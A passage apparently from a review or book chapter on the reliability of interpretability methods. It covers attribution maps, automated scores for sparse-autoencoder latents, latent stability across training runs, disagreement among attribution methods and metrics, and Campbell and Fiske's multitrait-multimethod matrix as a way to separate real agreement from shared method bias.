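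Tomsett and colleagues also calculated what they called inter-method reliability, which is high if images that score well with one attribution method also score well with the others. The average correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.67, depending on the metric. To measure internal consistency, they compared different metrics on maps from the same method. The single-pixel metric correlated with the highest-first metric at 0.34 at best. Even the average-colour and random-colour versions of the highest-first metric correlated at only 0.57 to 0.77, and the choice of colour changed the best-scoring method from gradient times input to DeepSHAP.

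The edge detector scored best on the lowest-first metric. It gives low scores to large areas of plain colour, and painting over those areas removes little that the classifier needs. The metric ranked the methods in the same order with both kinds of replacement colour, but the map it ranked first contains no information about the network.

Some attribution methods may work better on some images than on others, so low agreement between images isn't necessarily error. Tomsett and colleagues found that every metric's scores depended on the category of the image. Frogs, for example, did better than other categories on two of the three metrics. To separate real differences from noise, they would have had to score the same map repeatedly, perhaps with several sets of random colours. Although the rankings for single images were imprecise, the averages over 10,000 images were very precise, so a developer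 could still use the averages to choose a default method for this classifier. The experiment covered one small network, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as an illustration that such metrics can be unreliable, not as proof that they always are.

A follow-up by Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, had better results. They arranged four photographs in a grid, two of them from a target class such as "tabby cat". A good map for that class should put its positive scores on the cats and its negative scores elsewhere, so they could count right and wrong scores and calculate classifier metrics such as precision (the share of positive attribution that falls on the cats). On 10,000 grids from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.49 to 0.85.

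Some of this consistency probably comes from fixed tendencies of the methods. B-cos, for example, rarely gives negative scores, so it does badly on any measure that rewards them, regardless of the picture. Different measures also ranked the methods differently, and correlations between the methods' scores were mostly modest. Fresz and colleagues add that a method could get a perfect score by highlighting a single pixel in the right photograph.

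### Automated interpretability scores

The most thorough reliability study so far concerns automated interpretability scores. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, examined four of them. They differ in how the second language model (the scorer) tests the description that the first (the explainer) wrote from activating passages:

- Simulation asks the scorer to predict how strongly the latent will activate, and correlates the predictions with the real activations.
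- Detection asks it to pick out the passages that activate the latent.
- Fuzzing marks some of the words in a passage and asks whether they fit the description.
- Purity has the scorer rate how clearly passages express the described concept, then checks whether the latent is most active on the clear cases.

They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 latents per experiment. They changed one part of the procedure at a time. To vary the corpus, they used the Pile (the mixed collection of text on which the SAEs were trained), general web text from C4, Wikipedia and computer code. To vary the draw of passages, they took five random samples of ten from the hundred passages that activated each latent most. They also compared two explainers, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini, and had each description paraphrased three times. Gemini Flash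 did all the scoring. The table gives the ICC for Pythia first, then Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

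Simulation and detection are reliable when only the wording of the description changes. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which may inflate the result, but a smaller check with GPT-4o-mini as the paraphraser gave similar figures for these two metrics. Fuzzing is unreliable throughout. With new draws, the reliability of simulation and purity drops to about zero, even though this should be the most harmless change.

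For example, all five draws for one Pythia latent led to nearly the same description, roughly "algebraic equations and variable assignments". Its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Because the description hardly changed, van der Ben and colleagues attribute the spread in simulation scores to the passages used for scoring. Researchers therefore can't tell whether scores are stable by checking whether the descriptions agree.

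Van der Ben and colleagues' version of the ICC counts shifts in the average score between draws as error, and the average simulation score on Pythia moved from 0.52 in one draw to −0.12 in another. The negative ICCs, which they interpret as rankings less consistent than chance, may therefore partly reflect these shifts. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that without the shifts the ICC would be about 0.1 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus, which is still very poor. A uniform shift can't affect which ten latents score best, yet for simulation, the top-ten lists from two draws overlapped no more than random lists would.

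The averages rose and fell together in the two models, with the third draw highest and the fifth lowest in both. This is odd because, if every latent had its own random passages, the differences between draws should nearly cancel out over a hundred or more latents. Each draw may have picked the same positions in every latent's ranked list of passages. If so, some of the instability comes from this experiment's sampling procedure, and other procedures might give more stable results.

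Detection has the opposite problem. Its scores barely change under new draws, but its ICC is low because nearly all the latents score between 0.5 and 0.7. Small errors are therefore enough to reorder them, as with the newborn babies on the bathroom scale.

Van der Ben and colleagues mainly conclude that these choices matter more than the design of the SAE. For simulation on Pythia, they attribute 50% of the variance to the draw in one place and 59% in another, and only a few per cent to SAE architecture. These shares seem to leave out differences between latents, so the averages are easier to interpret. The average simulation score on Pythia ranged from 0.60 to 0.76 across three SAE architectures, from 0.57 to 0.71 across four corpora, and from −0.12 to 0.52 across five draws. If one paper reports 0.75 and another reports 0.60 for a different SAE, the gap could easily come from the passages.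 A comparison within one paper is safer if both SAEs are scored on the same corpus with the same sampling procedure, because a shift that affects both will cancel out.

The low ICCs across corpora are harder to interpret. A latent for comments in assembly code should score well on code but may have nothing to respond to in an encyclopedia, so a change in its score would reflect real specialisation. Some latents seem to change their meaning with the corpus. The explainer described one latent as "products, services, or technical processes" on the Pile but as "disclosures, revelations, or directives" on Wikipedia, and its simulation score fell from 0.81 to 0.44. Another latent responded to bacteria in ordinary text and to computer viruses in code, and scored well on both.

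Van der Ben and colleagues reply that specialisation can't explain disagreement between the Pile and C4, which are both general text. This is reasonable, but the overlap figure they quote for that pair is the same as their Pythia average over all pairs of corpora, so it doesn't show the overlap between the Pile and C4 specifically. Changing the corpus also changes the passages, which is enough on its own to change a simulation score. A better experiment would take several samples from each corpus. If a latent's scores agreed within each corpus but differed between corpora, specialisation would be the likely cause.

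Van der Ben and colleagues suggest repeating an evaluation with several draws and treating the scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the lists of top latents overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. Their reporting checklist includes the corpus (with its size and domain), the number of activating passages and how the researchers selected them, the number of independent draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. It omits the scorer, although earlier work found that a weaker scorer lowers some scores.

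### Do two SAEs find the same latents?

All of this assumes that the latents stay the same, but training a second SAE produces a new dictionary whose latents may be different.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs, each with about 33,000 latents, on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both saw the same text in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. For each latent, an SAE uses one direction to read the model's activations and another to rebuild them. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of one SAE with those of the other to make the paired directions as similar as possible overall, doing this separately for each kind of direction. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7, an angle of at most about 45 degrees. This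 threshold is fairly loose, although unrelated directions in a space of this size are nearly at right angles.

Only 42% of the latents were shared, and only 30% for an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Overlap decreased with dictionary size and increased with longer training. SAEs with the standard sparsity penalty overlapped more with each other than TopK SAEs did, which set all but the $k$ largest activations for each input to zero.

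Some of the unshared latents are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description got a detection score of 0.87. Its partner in the other SAE responded to word fragments, and the two had a similarity of 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

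Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a latent had, on average, about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because the model and the SAEs were different and a match in this study required only one of the two directions to be similar. The average also doesn't describe a typical latent, since most reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none.

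The unstable latents mattered less to the language model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents from the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much the predictions got worse. Because unstable latents are active less often, the researchers removed four of them for every stable one, but removing the stable ones still did far more harm. Descriptions of unstable latents were also more often about spelling, with 39% mentioning a substring, compared with 11% for stable latents.

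The unstable directions changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space. Two SAEs can cover the same region and divide it up differently, just as two different pairs of axes can describe every point on the same sheet of paper. A claim about the whole region could then be reliable even if claims about individual latents in it are not.

The amount of training data also affects which latents an SAE learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that matched the reference by Paulo and Belrose's rule rose from 2.2% at 5 million tokens to 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million. The SAEs trained on less data already had reconstructions close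 to the reference in quality, so checking reconstruction alone would not reveal that most of their latents did not yet match.

Ghosh and colleagues varied the data but not the seed, so their figures don't show how well two full-sized SAEs would match. In two of the three matched pairs they print as examples, the latent has the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs began from the same random weights. A shared start tends to increase agreement, so independent runs might match even less.

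A latent can also be inconsistent within a single SAE. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, checked whether latents that were active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase of it. In TopK SAEs on GPT-2, common latents nearly always did. For rare latents, the probability fell from 0.65 to 0.50 as $k$ rose from 32 to 128, while the reconstruction improved. Many rare latents only just make it into the top $k$, so a slight change of wording can push them out. But some latents should switch off, such as one for the word "not" when "not happy" becomes "without joy". A latent for negation should stay active. Researchers therefore need some idea of what a latent measures before they can say which changes of wording shouldn't affect it.

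### Concept activation vectors

Concept activation vectors depend on the examples that a researcher collects, including the random ones that serve as a contrast. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) includes tests of a variant that replaces the single direction with a region of activation space. The variant's score for a concept is the fraction of inputs that fall inside the region. The tests used a BERT language model and film reviews, and the variance of the scores over repeated runs roughly followed

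$$\text{variance} = \frac{a}{N} + b$$

where $N$ is the number of examples per concept set. More examples shrink the first term but not the second. At one layer, $b$ was 0.004, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.06. At another it was 0.037, or a standard deviation of about 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no number of examples would bring it lower if the formula holds.

The vector's stability also depends on how it is calculated. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) used two clouds of points in a plane, where the right direction from one cloud to the other is known. A vector taken from the weights of a hard-margin support vector machine changed with the random seed, because this classifier sets its boundary by the few points closest to the other cloud. A vector based on how all the points vary with their label kept pointing in the right direction. This is a toy example, but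 it suggests that some of the instability is easy to avoid.

### When low reliability defeats a claim

Low reliability limits validity because, by the attenuation formula, a score's correlation with the construct it is meant to measure can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. Detection scores on Pythia had a reliability of 0.18 under new draws, so their correlation with how interpretable a latent really is could be at most about 0.42.

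High reliability removes this limit on validity but doesn't show that a method is valid. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives no attribution to a black pupil on every run, and an edge detector always draws the same outlines. Repeating the measurement can't reveal these errors, because they are the same each time and so count as part of the true score.

Whether low reliability is fatal depends on the claim. Suppose a researcher picks out a latent as unusually interpretable because of its detection score from a single draw. At a reliability of 0.18 the choice is mostly luck, but averaging would help. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of $n$ repetitions:

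$$\rho_n = \frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

About eleven draws would raise the reliability of the detection score to 0.7, but no practical number would be enough for a simulation score whose reliability is zero. A claim about the average over thousands of latents needs much less reliability for each one, unless the errors all shift together, as they did in van der Ben and colleagues' draws.

For SAEs, claims about what a model lacks are the most at risk. If an auditor searches a dictionary for a latent related to deception and finds none, another seed might have produced one. Paulo and Belrose's results make it unsafe to conclude from a single SAE that the model has no such representation. Even when they compared nine SAEs, many latents appeared in only one.

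The latent for country names in court citations has a fixed direction in one model, so anyone with the model and the SAE can test that direction on new text, or change it and watch the output. If it passes, a positive claim about the latent can be true even though other SAEs didn't find it. Their failure to find it still counts against calling the latent one of the model's basic units, because that is a claim about the model, which was the same in every run.

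## What does it show when methods agree or disagree?

Reliable methods can contradict each other. One attribution method may rank an applicant's income first on every run, while another ranks missed payments first just as consistently. One may be wrong, or they may measure different things, and the contradiction alone doesn't show which.

### How often attribution methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Nearly all thought raw scores from different methods were not comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs. Krishna and colleagues based six measures of agreement on these comparisons.

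Suppose two methods explain a bank's approval score. One lists the features, from most to least important, as missed payments (−), income (+), debt (−) and age (+). The other lists them as missed payments (+), debt (−), income (+) and age (+). The first four measures use only the top three features in this example.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that appear in both lists | 3/3 |
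| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both at the same position | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the full rankings | 0.8 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all feature pairs in the same order | 5/6 |

The agreement score for the same two explanations ranges from 0 to 1, depending on which of the six measures is used. An applicant who wants to know whether missed payments counted against them needs the sign of that feature's attribution, which four of the measures don't account for.

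Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to models that made predictions about criminal defendants (the COMPAS dataset, with seven features), German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. Three of the methods were the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The other three were SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input; LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs for altered copies of the input; and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values.

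On COMPAS, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. On news articles, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored large patches, and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

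These figures should be compared with the agreement expected by chance. COMPAS has only seven features, so any two sets of five share at least three. Feature agreement therefore can't fall below 0.6, and random rankings would average 0.71. Rank agreement is much stricter. Krishna and colleagues interpret values below 0.1 as disagreement on over 90% of the top words, but a word that moves from third place to fourth also counts as a disagreement.

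In a second study, 25 participants saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They picked KernelSHAP 67% of the time and gradient times input 7% of the time. The most common reasons were a method's theory or publication date (33%) and a better match with intuition (32%). Fourteen participants had faced such conflicts in their own work. Of these, seven used personal rules such as choosing a favourite method, five had no way to decide, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness.

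### Text models and newer systems

*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) had already found similar conflicts in text classifiers. It compared LIME, integrated gradients, DeepSHAP, Grad-SHAP (which approximates Shapley values with gradients) and DeepLIFT (which compares a network's activations with those for a reference input). It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and −1 if they reverse every pair. Across pairs of methods that were not closely related, the average τ was 0.43 for an LSTM (an older type of network that reads words in sequence) and 0.11 for DistilBERT (a small transformer, the design behind today's language models). A τ of 0.11 means that two methods put only about 55% of word pairs in the same order.

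Neely and colleagues criticised a practice they called "agreement as evaluation". Other researchers had judged attention weights, which control how much a model draws on each word, by how well they correlated with attribution scores. But no attribution method is an established standard, and several rankings may be equally faithful. A film review may contain only two or three decisive words, yet Kendall's τ weights every pair of words equally, including pairs of unimportant ones. Neely and colleagues recommended diagnostic tests instead. In the longer version, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), they suggested having people check whether explanations match human intuition, but this measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

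Newer systems show similar patterns. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) asked language models to explain their decisions about whether two records describe the same thing. Each model scored the features and also proposed changes that would reverse its decision. ChatGPT-5 often proposed changing features it had given low scores, and Llama-3.1 did so even more often. Claude-4.6's scores and proposed changes agreed more. This agreement would mean little if a model had used its scores to choose the changes, as one model said it did.

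*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared 12 methods that trace a language model's output to training examples rather than to input features. Methods of the same type, such as those that compare gradients, agreed well with each other, but methods of different types did not, largely because they define similarity differently. Methods that match words picked up superficial features of the prompts, while methods that use the model's internal representations seemed to pick up patterns of behaviour.

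### Noise, different constructs and error

Disagreement can come from noise, from a difference in what the methods measure, or from a mistake by at least one of them. Noise is the easiest to check. LIME and KernelSHAP rely on random samples, so two runs of the same method can differ when there are too few samples, and noise lowers the correlation between any two methods. For COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues ran KernelSHAP on all 128 subsets of the seven features, which gives exact Shapley values, and increased the number of samples for the other methods until their results stabilized. Noise therefore explains little of the disagreement they found.

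Differences in what methods measure are harder to notice when the methods share a name. Psychologists use the term "jingle fallacy" for the assumption that two things are the same because they have the same name. This mistake is easy to make with "faithfulness". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines three common definitions and shows that any two of them can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. One definition, sufficiency, measures how far the model's score falls when the model sees only the selected words (a small fall is good). Another, comprehensiveness, measures how far the score falls when those words are deleted (a large fall is good).

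Suppose a classifier gives the review "Great film, never dull" a positive score of 0.95. It gives "great" alone 0.90 and "never" alone 0.50. Removing "great" lowers the review's score to 0.80, while removing "never" leaves "Great film, dull", which scores 0.45. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, both calculated correctly, then disagree about which word better explains the score. "Great" is better by sufficiency, because keeping only that word lowers the score by 0.05, compared with 0.45 for "never". "Never" is better by comprehensiveness, because deleting it lowers the score by 0.50, compared with 0.15 for "great".

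Shanklin and colleagues see these as different ways to make one vague requirement precise, rather than as separate concepts. They want researchers to justify their choice by how the explanation will be used. One such use is in the notices in which US lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit. On either view, a good sufficiency score cannot replace a good comprehensiveness score.

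The same mistake is possible with "good" SAE latents. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sorted latents by interpretability and by how well they steered the model's output. In one SAE, 49% of the interpretable latents also steered well, compared with 41% of the others, so the two properties were almost unrelated. In another, the interpretable latents were less likely to steer well than the others (45% against 58%).

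A probe's name can also be misleading. *Probing the Probes* (2025) trained probes without any examples of the concept they were supposed to detect. These probes still averaged 74% accuracy across 148 concepts, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. A probe called "striped" can therefore agree with a real stripe detector on most pictures without having learned to detect stripes.

The opposite mistake is the jangle fallacy, assuming that two things differ because they have different names. Sarpong and Commey list several cases, including a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that gives exactly the same scores as gradient times input in a network that uses only ReLUs and has no bias terms (constants added to a neuron's total). An analyst who reported that both methods highlighted the same pixels in such a network would have only one piece of evidence.

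Some disagreements show that a method is wrong. Grad-SHAP and DeepSHAP both approximate Shapley values, but on one set of film reviews Neely and colleagues found a rank correlation (τ) between them of 0.81 for the LSTM and only 0.04 for DistilBERT. Two good approximations of the same ranking would be correlated, so at least one must have been poor for DistilBERT, perhaps partly because Grad-SHAP uses random samples. On the same reviews, the correlation between DeepLIFT and integrated gradients fell from 0.87 for the LSTM to 0.05 for DistilBERT. Sarpong and Commey note that these two methods are equivalent only under conditions that exclude skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. DistilBERT has skip connections, so researchers should check before using DeepLIFT there in place of integrated gradients to save compute.

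A method may also be biased towards particular words or positions. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tests six methods for such biases, partly with artificial sequences of full stops and commas. If one method is biased towards the start of a text and another towards the end, they will disagree whatever the model does.

### A protocol for investigating disagreement

Sarpong and Commey propose a four-step protocol:

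1. Check that both methods explain the same output number and use the same features, such as whole words or pixels.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by comparing it with a run that uses more computation.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the methods still differ after everything in the first three steps matches.

Many published comparisons would fail at an early step of the protocol. Comparing the gradient with KernelSHAP, for instance, fails at the second step because the gradient has neither a baseline nor a value function.

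The protocol rests on a stronger claim, that we should not expect methods to agree if their baselines or value functions differ. Changing the baseline changed the scores for the product function, and it can reverse the order of the features even for a simple sum. For $f = x_1 + x_2$ at the input $(2, 3)$, integrated gradients gives $(2, 3)$ from a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$ from a baseline of $(0, 3)$.

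But Sarpong and Commey go on to write, "Disagreement under different choices reflects the choices, not the model." This is too strong, as an example from Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, shows. Their model is

$$f = 3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4$$

where $X_3$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and $X_4$ is $X_3$ plus random noise. Suppose $X_4 = 2$ and an analyst wants its effect on its own. If absent features take values from the data as a whole, the effect is 4. If they take values that typically accompany $X_4 = 2$, it is about 4.96, because $X_3$ is then almost certainly 1. The extra 0.96 exists only because the model uses $X_3$. Without that term, both calculations would give 4. An analyst who knows how the two methods differ can therefore learn something about the model from the gap.

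The same model shows a weakness in the protocol. Suppose $X_1$ averages zero, $X_2$ is equally often 1 and −1, and the input is $X_1 = 2$, $X_2 = 1$. The effect of $X_1$ with every other feature averaged out is 0, because $X_2$ reverses it half the time. The effect of averaging out $X_1$ while keeping the other features is 6. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally and gives 3. All three measures use the same output, features and value function and have no approximation error, so the protocol would report a substantive disagreement even though all three are correct. It needs another step that compares how methods treat interactions.

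Herbinger and colleagues prove that, when methods handle absent features in the same way, such gaps consist entirely of interactions. They use this to divide the data into regions where the methods agree. Among cases with $X_2 = 1$, the first term is $3X_1$, and all three methods give 6. Complex models tend to have more interactions, which may help explain why Krishna and colleagues found similar or greater disagreement for a neural network than for logistic regression. They suggested that methods make more mistakes on complex models.

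### Do the evaluation metrics agree?

If metrics agreed, they could help settle disputes between methods. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, compared 14 metrics on nine attribution methods and three dummy methods: random noise, an edge detector and a blurred spot in the centre of the image. They used 2,000 images from ImageNet with two classifiers, and 2,000 from CIFAR-10 with a third.

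Some metrics were almost duplicates. "Sparseness" and "complexity", which both measure how concentrated a map is, had a Kendall's τ of at least 0.94 on all three classifiers. Twelve methods make 66 pairs, so the two metrics' rankings differed on at most two pairs per classifier. The average and maximum change in a map under small changes to the image agreed nearly as closely (τ of 0.88 to 1.0). These are jangle cases, and reporting both metrics in either case adds little.

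The six faithfulness metrics were much less consistent. No two of them correlated significantly on all three classifiers, but with only 12 methods and a correction for multiple tests, a moderate correlation could easily miss significance, so the metrics may still be related. The replacement colour had a clearer effect. Pixel flipping works like Tomsett and colleagues' highest-first metric. Switching its replacements between black, white, uniform and random changed the ranking of the methods so much that some correlations between the rankings were below 0.2. For selectivity, which replaces whole patches, the correlations stayed above 0.85.

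No faithfulness metric consistently ranked all three dummies badly. Pixel flipping and selectivity ranked random noise well on one type of classifier, and another metric ranked the central spot first on one dataset and last on the other. Like Tomsett and colleagues' edge detector, none of the dummies uses the model, so a high score on these metrics isn't enough to show that a method does. However, a dummy can sometimes score well without the metric being wrong. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so the central spot may often cover the pixels that matter.

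The meaning of a dummy's rank also depends on what the metric is for. The central spot never changes, so it correctly ranked as the most robust map. Random noise changes every time, so it did well on the metrics that randomise the model's weights or the class to be explained. It would be a mistake to treat any of these scores as a measure of faithfulness.

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from 13 methods and 17 metrics on models that read scanned documents. Several faithfulness metrics agreed moderately or strongly, although monotonicity and infidelity were unreliable. Occlusion was the most faithful method overall, but part of its advantage may come from its similarity to many faithfulness metrics, which also replace features and measure how the output changes.

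### Consensus explanations

A tempting response to disagreement is to average the methods. Suppose each method's score is the correct value $T$ plus an error $C$ common to all the methods and an independent error $E_m$ of its own. The average over $n$ methods then has an error variance of

$$\sigma_C^2 + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{n}$$

Averaging the scores from several methods reduces the error that is independent across methods, but not the error they share. If the two kinds of error have equal variance, averaging five methods removes 40% of the total error variance, and no number of methods can remove more than half. For example, gradient times input, integrated gradients with a black baseline and occlusion with a black patch all give a black pixel a score of zero, so their average does too.

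The formula also assumes that every method estimates the same $T$. For the product function $x_1x_2$ at $(2, 3)$, the gradient is $(3, 2)$ and integrated gradients from a baseline of ones gives $(2, 3)$. Their average, $(2.5, 2.5)$, suggests that the features matter equally, which is wrong both for small changes and for the change from that baseline. Rescaling the scores first, as most averages would require, doesn't help here. Averaging also counts a method twice if it appears under two names. It is most useful for repeated runs of a single method such as LIME, where the differences are noise.

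In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) make agreement between explanation methods part of the model's training objective. The resulting model could have weaker interactions, in which case the methods would agree for a good reason. The methods could also agree because they make the same mistakes on that model. The level of agreement can't distinguish these outcomes, because training has raised it directly.

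## How can real agreement be separated from shared-method bias?

Two attribution methods can agree because both track what a model relies on, or because they share an error, such as giving long words high scores. The correlation between them could be the same in both cases. Psychologists distinguish these cases by using each method to measure at least two different traits. If two methods agree almost as well when they measure different traits as when they measure the same one, most of their agreement doesn't come from the trait.

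### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

The psychologist E. L. Thorndike noticed in 1920 that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voices. The two qualities can hardly be that closely related, so the raters' general impression of each teacher probably affected both. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, concluded that every test combines a trait with a method of measuring it, and that scores can vary because of either.

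They proposed correlating every combination of trait and method with every other, which produces a multitrait-multimethod (MTMM) matrix. The matrix below uses invented numbers for two attribution methods, one based on gradients and one on removing words. The two traits are each word's contribution to a news classifier's "sport" score and its contribution to the "finance" score. The correlations are across words.

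| | Gradient, sport | Gradient, finance | Removal, sport | Removal, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gradient, sport** | (0.80) | | | |
| **Gradient, finance** | 0.50 | (0.80) | | |
| **Removal, sport** | 0.70 | 0.40 | (0.80) | |
| **Removal, finance** | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.50 | (0.80) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities. The cells that involve only one method form a monomethod block, and the four cells at the bottom left, which pair the two methods, form a heteromethod block. The diagonal of the heteromethod block (0.70 and 0.70) holds the correlations between different methods of measuring the same trait. Campbell and Fiske call it the validity diagonal and set four criteria:

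1. The values on the validity diagonal should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing.
2. They should be higher than the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method (0.70 against 0.40).
3. They should be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method (0.70 against 0.50).
4. The traits should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever methods measure them. (This needs at least three traits.)

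The first criterion concerns convergent validity and the other three concern discriminant validity.

Most of the psychological tests that Campbell and Fiske examined did badly. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. Reporting only a correlation from the validity diagonal, such as the 0.13, would have hidden how strongly the method affected the ratings.

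Methods can also be more or less independent. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between methods that are as different as possible, with a continuum in between. In one study of trainee psychologists, staff and teammates agreed well about who was assertive (0.71), but the staff had seen the teammates' ratings before making their own, so the two sets of ratings were not fully independent. Trainees' self-ratings agreed less with their teammates' ratings (0.46).

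### What the correlations are made of

Suppose that the score for trait $t$ from method $m$ is the sum of a trait part, a method part and an error:

$$X_{tm} = T_t + M_m + E_{tm}$$

The three parts are uncorrelated, and their variances $\tau$, $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ add up to 1. The method part is whatever a method adds to its scores regardless of the trait, such as higher scores for long words. Let $r_T$ be the correlation between the two traits and $r_M$ the correlation between the two method parts. Because every score has a variance of 1, the correlation between two scores equals their covariance. The errors are uncorrelated across scores, so this covariance is the covariance between the trait parts plus the covariance between the method parts.

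The matrix above comes from a trait variance of 0.3, a method variance of 0.5, uncorrelated traits and method parts that correlate at 0.8:

| Comparison | Expected correlation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, same method, repeated | $\tau + \mu$ | $0.3 + 0.5 = 0.80$ |
| Same trait, different methods | $\tau + \mu r_M$ | $0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.70$ |
| Different traits, same method | $\tau r_T + \mu$ | $0 + 0.5 = 0.50$ |
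| Different traits, different methods | $\tau r_T + \mu r_M$ | $0 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.40$ |

This matrix meets the first three criteria. Of the 0.70, 0.40 is bias that the methods share, and only the remaining 0.30 reflects the trait. A researcher who saw only the 0.70 would probably conclude that the methods confirm each other.

The third criterion is weaker than it looks. Subtracting one formula from the other shows that a matrix meets it when

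$$\tau(1 - r_T) > \mu(1 - r_M)$$

The right-hand side shrinks as the methods become more alike. In the example it is 0.10, below the 0.30 on the left. If the two methods had unrelated biases, the right-hand side would be 0.50. The correlation between methods for the same trait would then be only 0.30, and the matrix would fail the criterion even though the scores contained as much of the trait as before. So a researcher can improve a matrix's result on the criterion by replacing a dissimilar second method with a near copy of the first.

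Campbell and Fiske saw that overlapping methods raise every value in the heteromethod block. They thought researchers could probably hope only for evidence of relative validity, which is how far the validity diagonal exceeds the values around it.

### Where interpretability methods share parts

Attribution methods and evaluation metrics with different names often share components, and each shared component can introduce the same error into every method and metric that uses it.

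| Shared part | Examples | Possible shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the input | Gradient, gradient times input | Low scores for features whose effect has levelled off |
| Baseline | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion | A score of zero for any feature already at its baseline value |
| Way of removing features | Occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP, deletion metrics | Scores that depend on how the model handles unnatural inputs |
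| Activation data | Descriptions of latents and the scores for those descriptions | Latents that look narrower than they are, because the text lacks other cases |
| Language-model judge | Simulation, detection, fuzzing | Higher scores for latents on topics the judge handles well |

Feature removal is the most widespread of these. In *Explaining by Removing* (2020), Covert, Lundberg and Lee showed that 26 existing methods, including LIME and SHAP (a family of methods based on Shapley values), work by simulating the removal of features. According to their shorter paper, *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), three choices fully specify each method: how to remove features, which aspect of the model's behaviour to analyse, and how to summarise each feature's influence. Two methods that remove features in the same way will share any error that comes from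 it.

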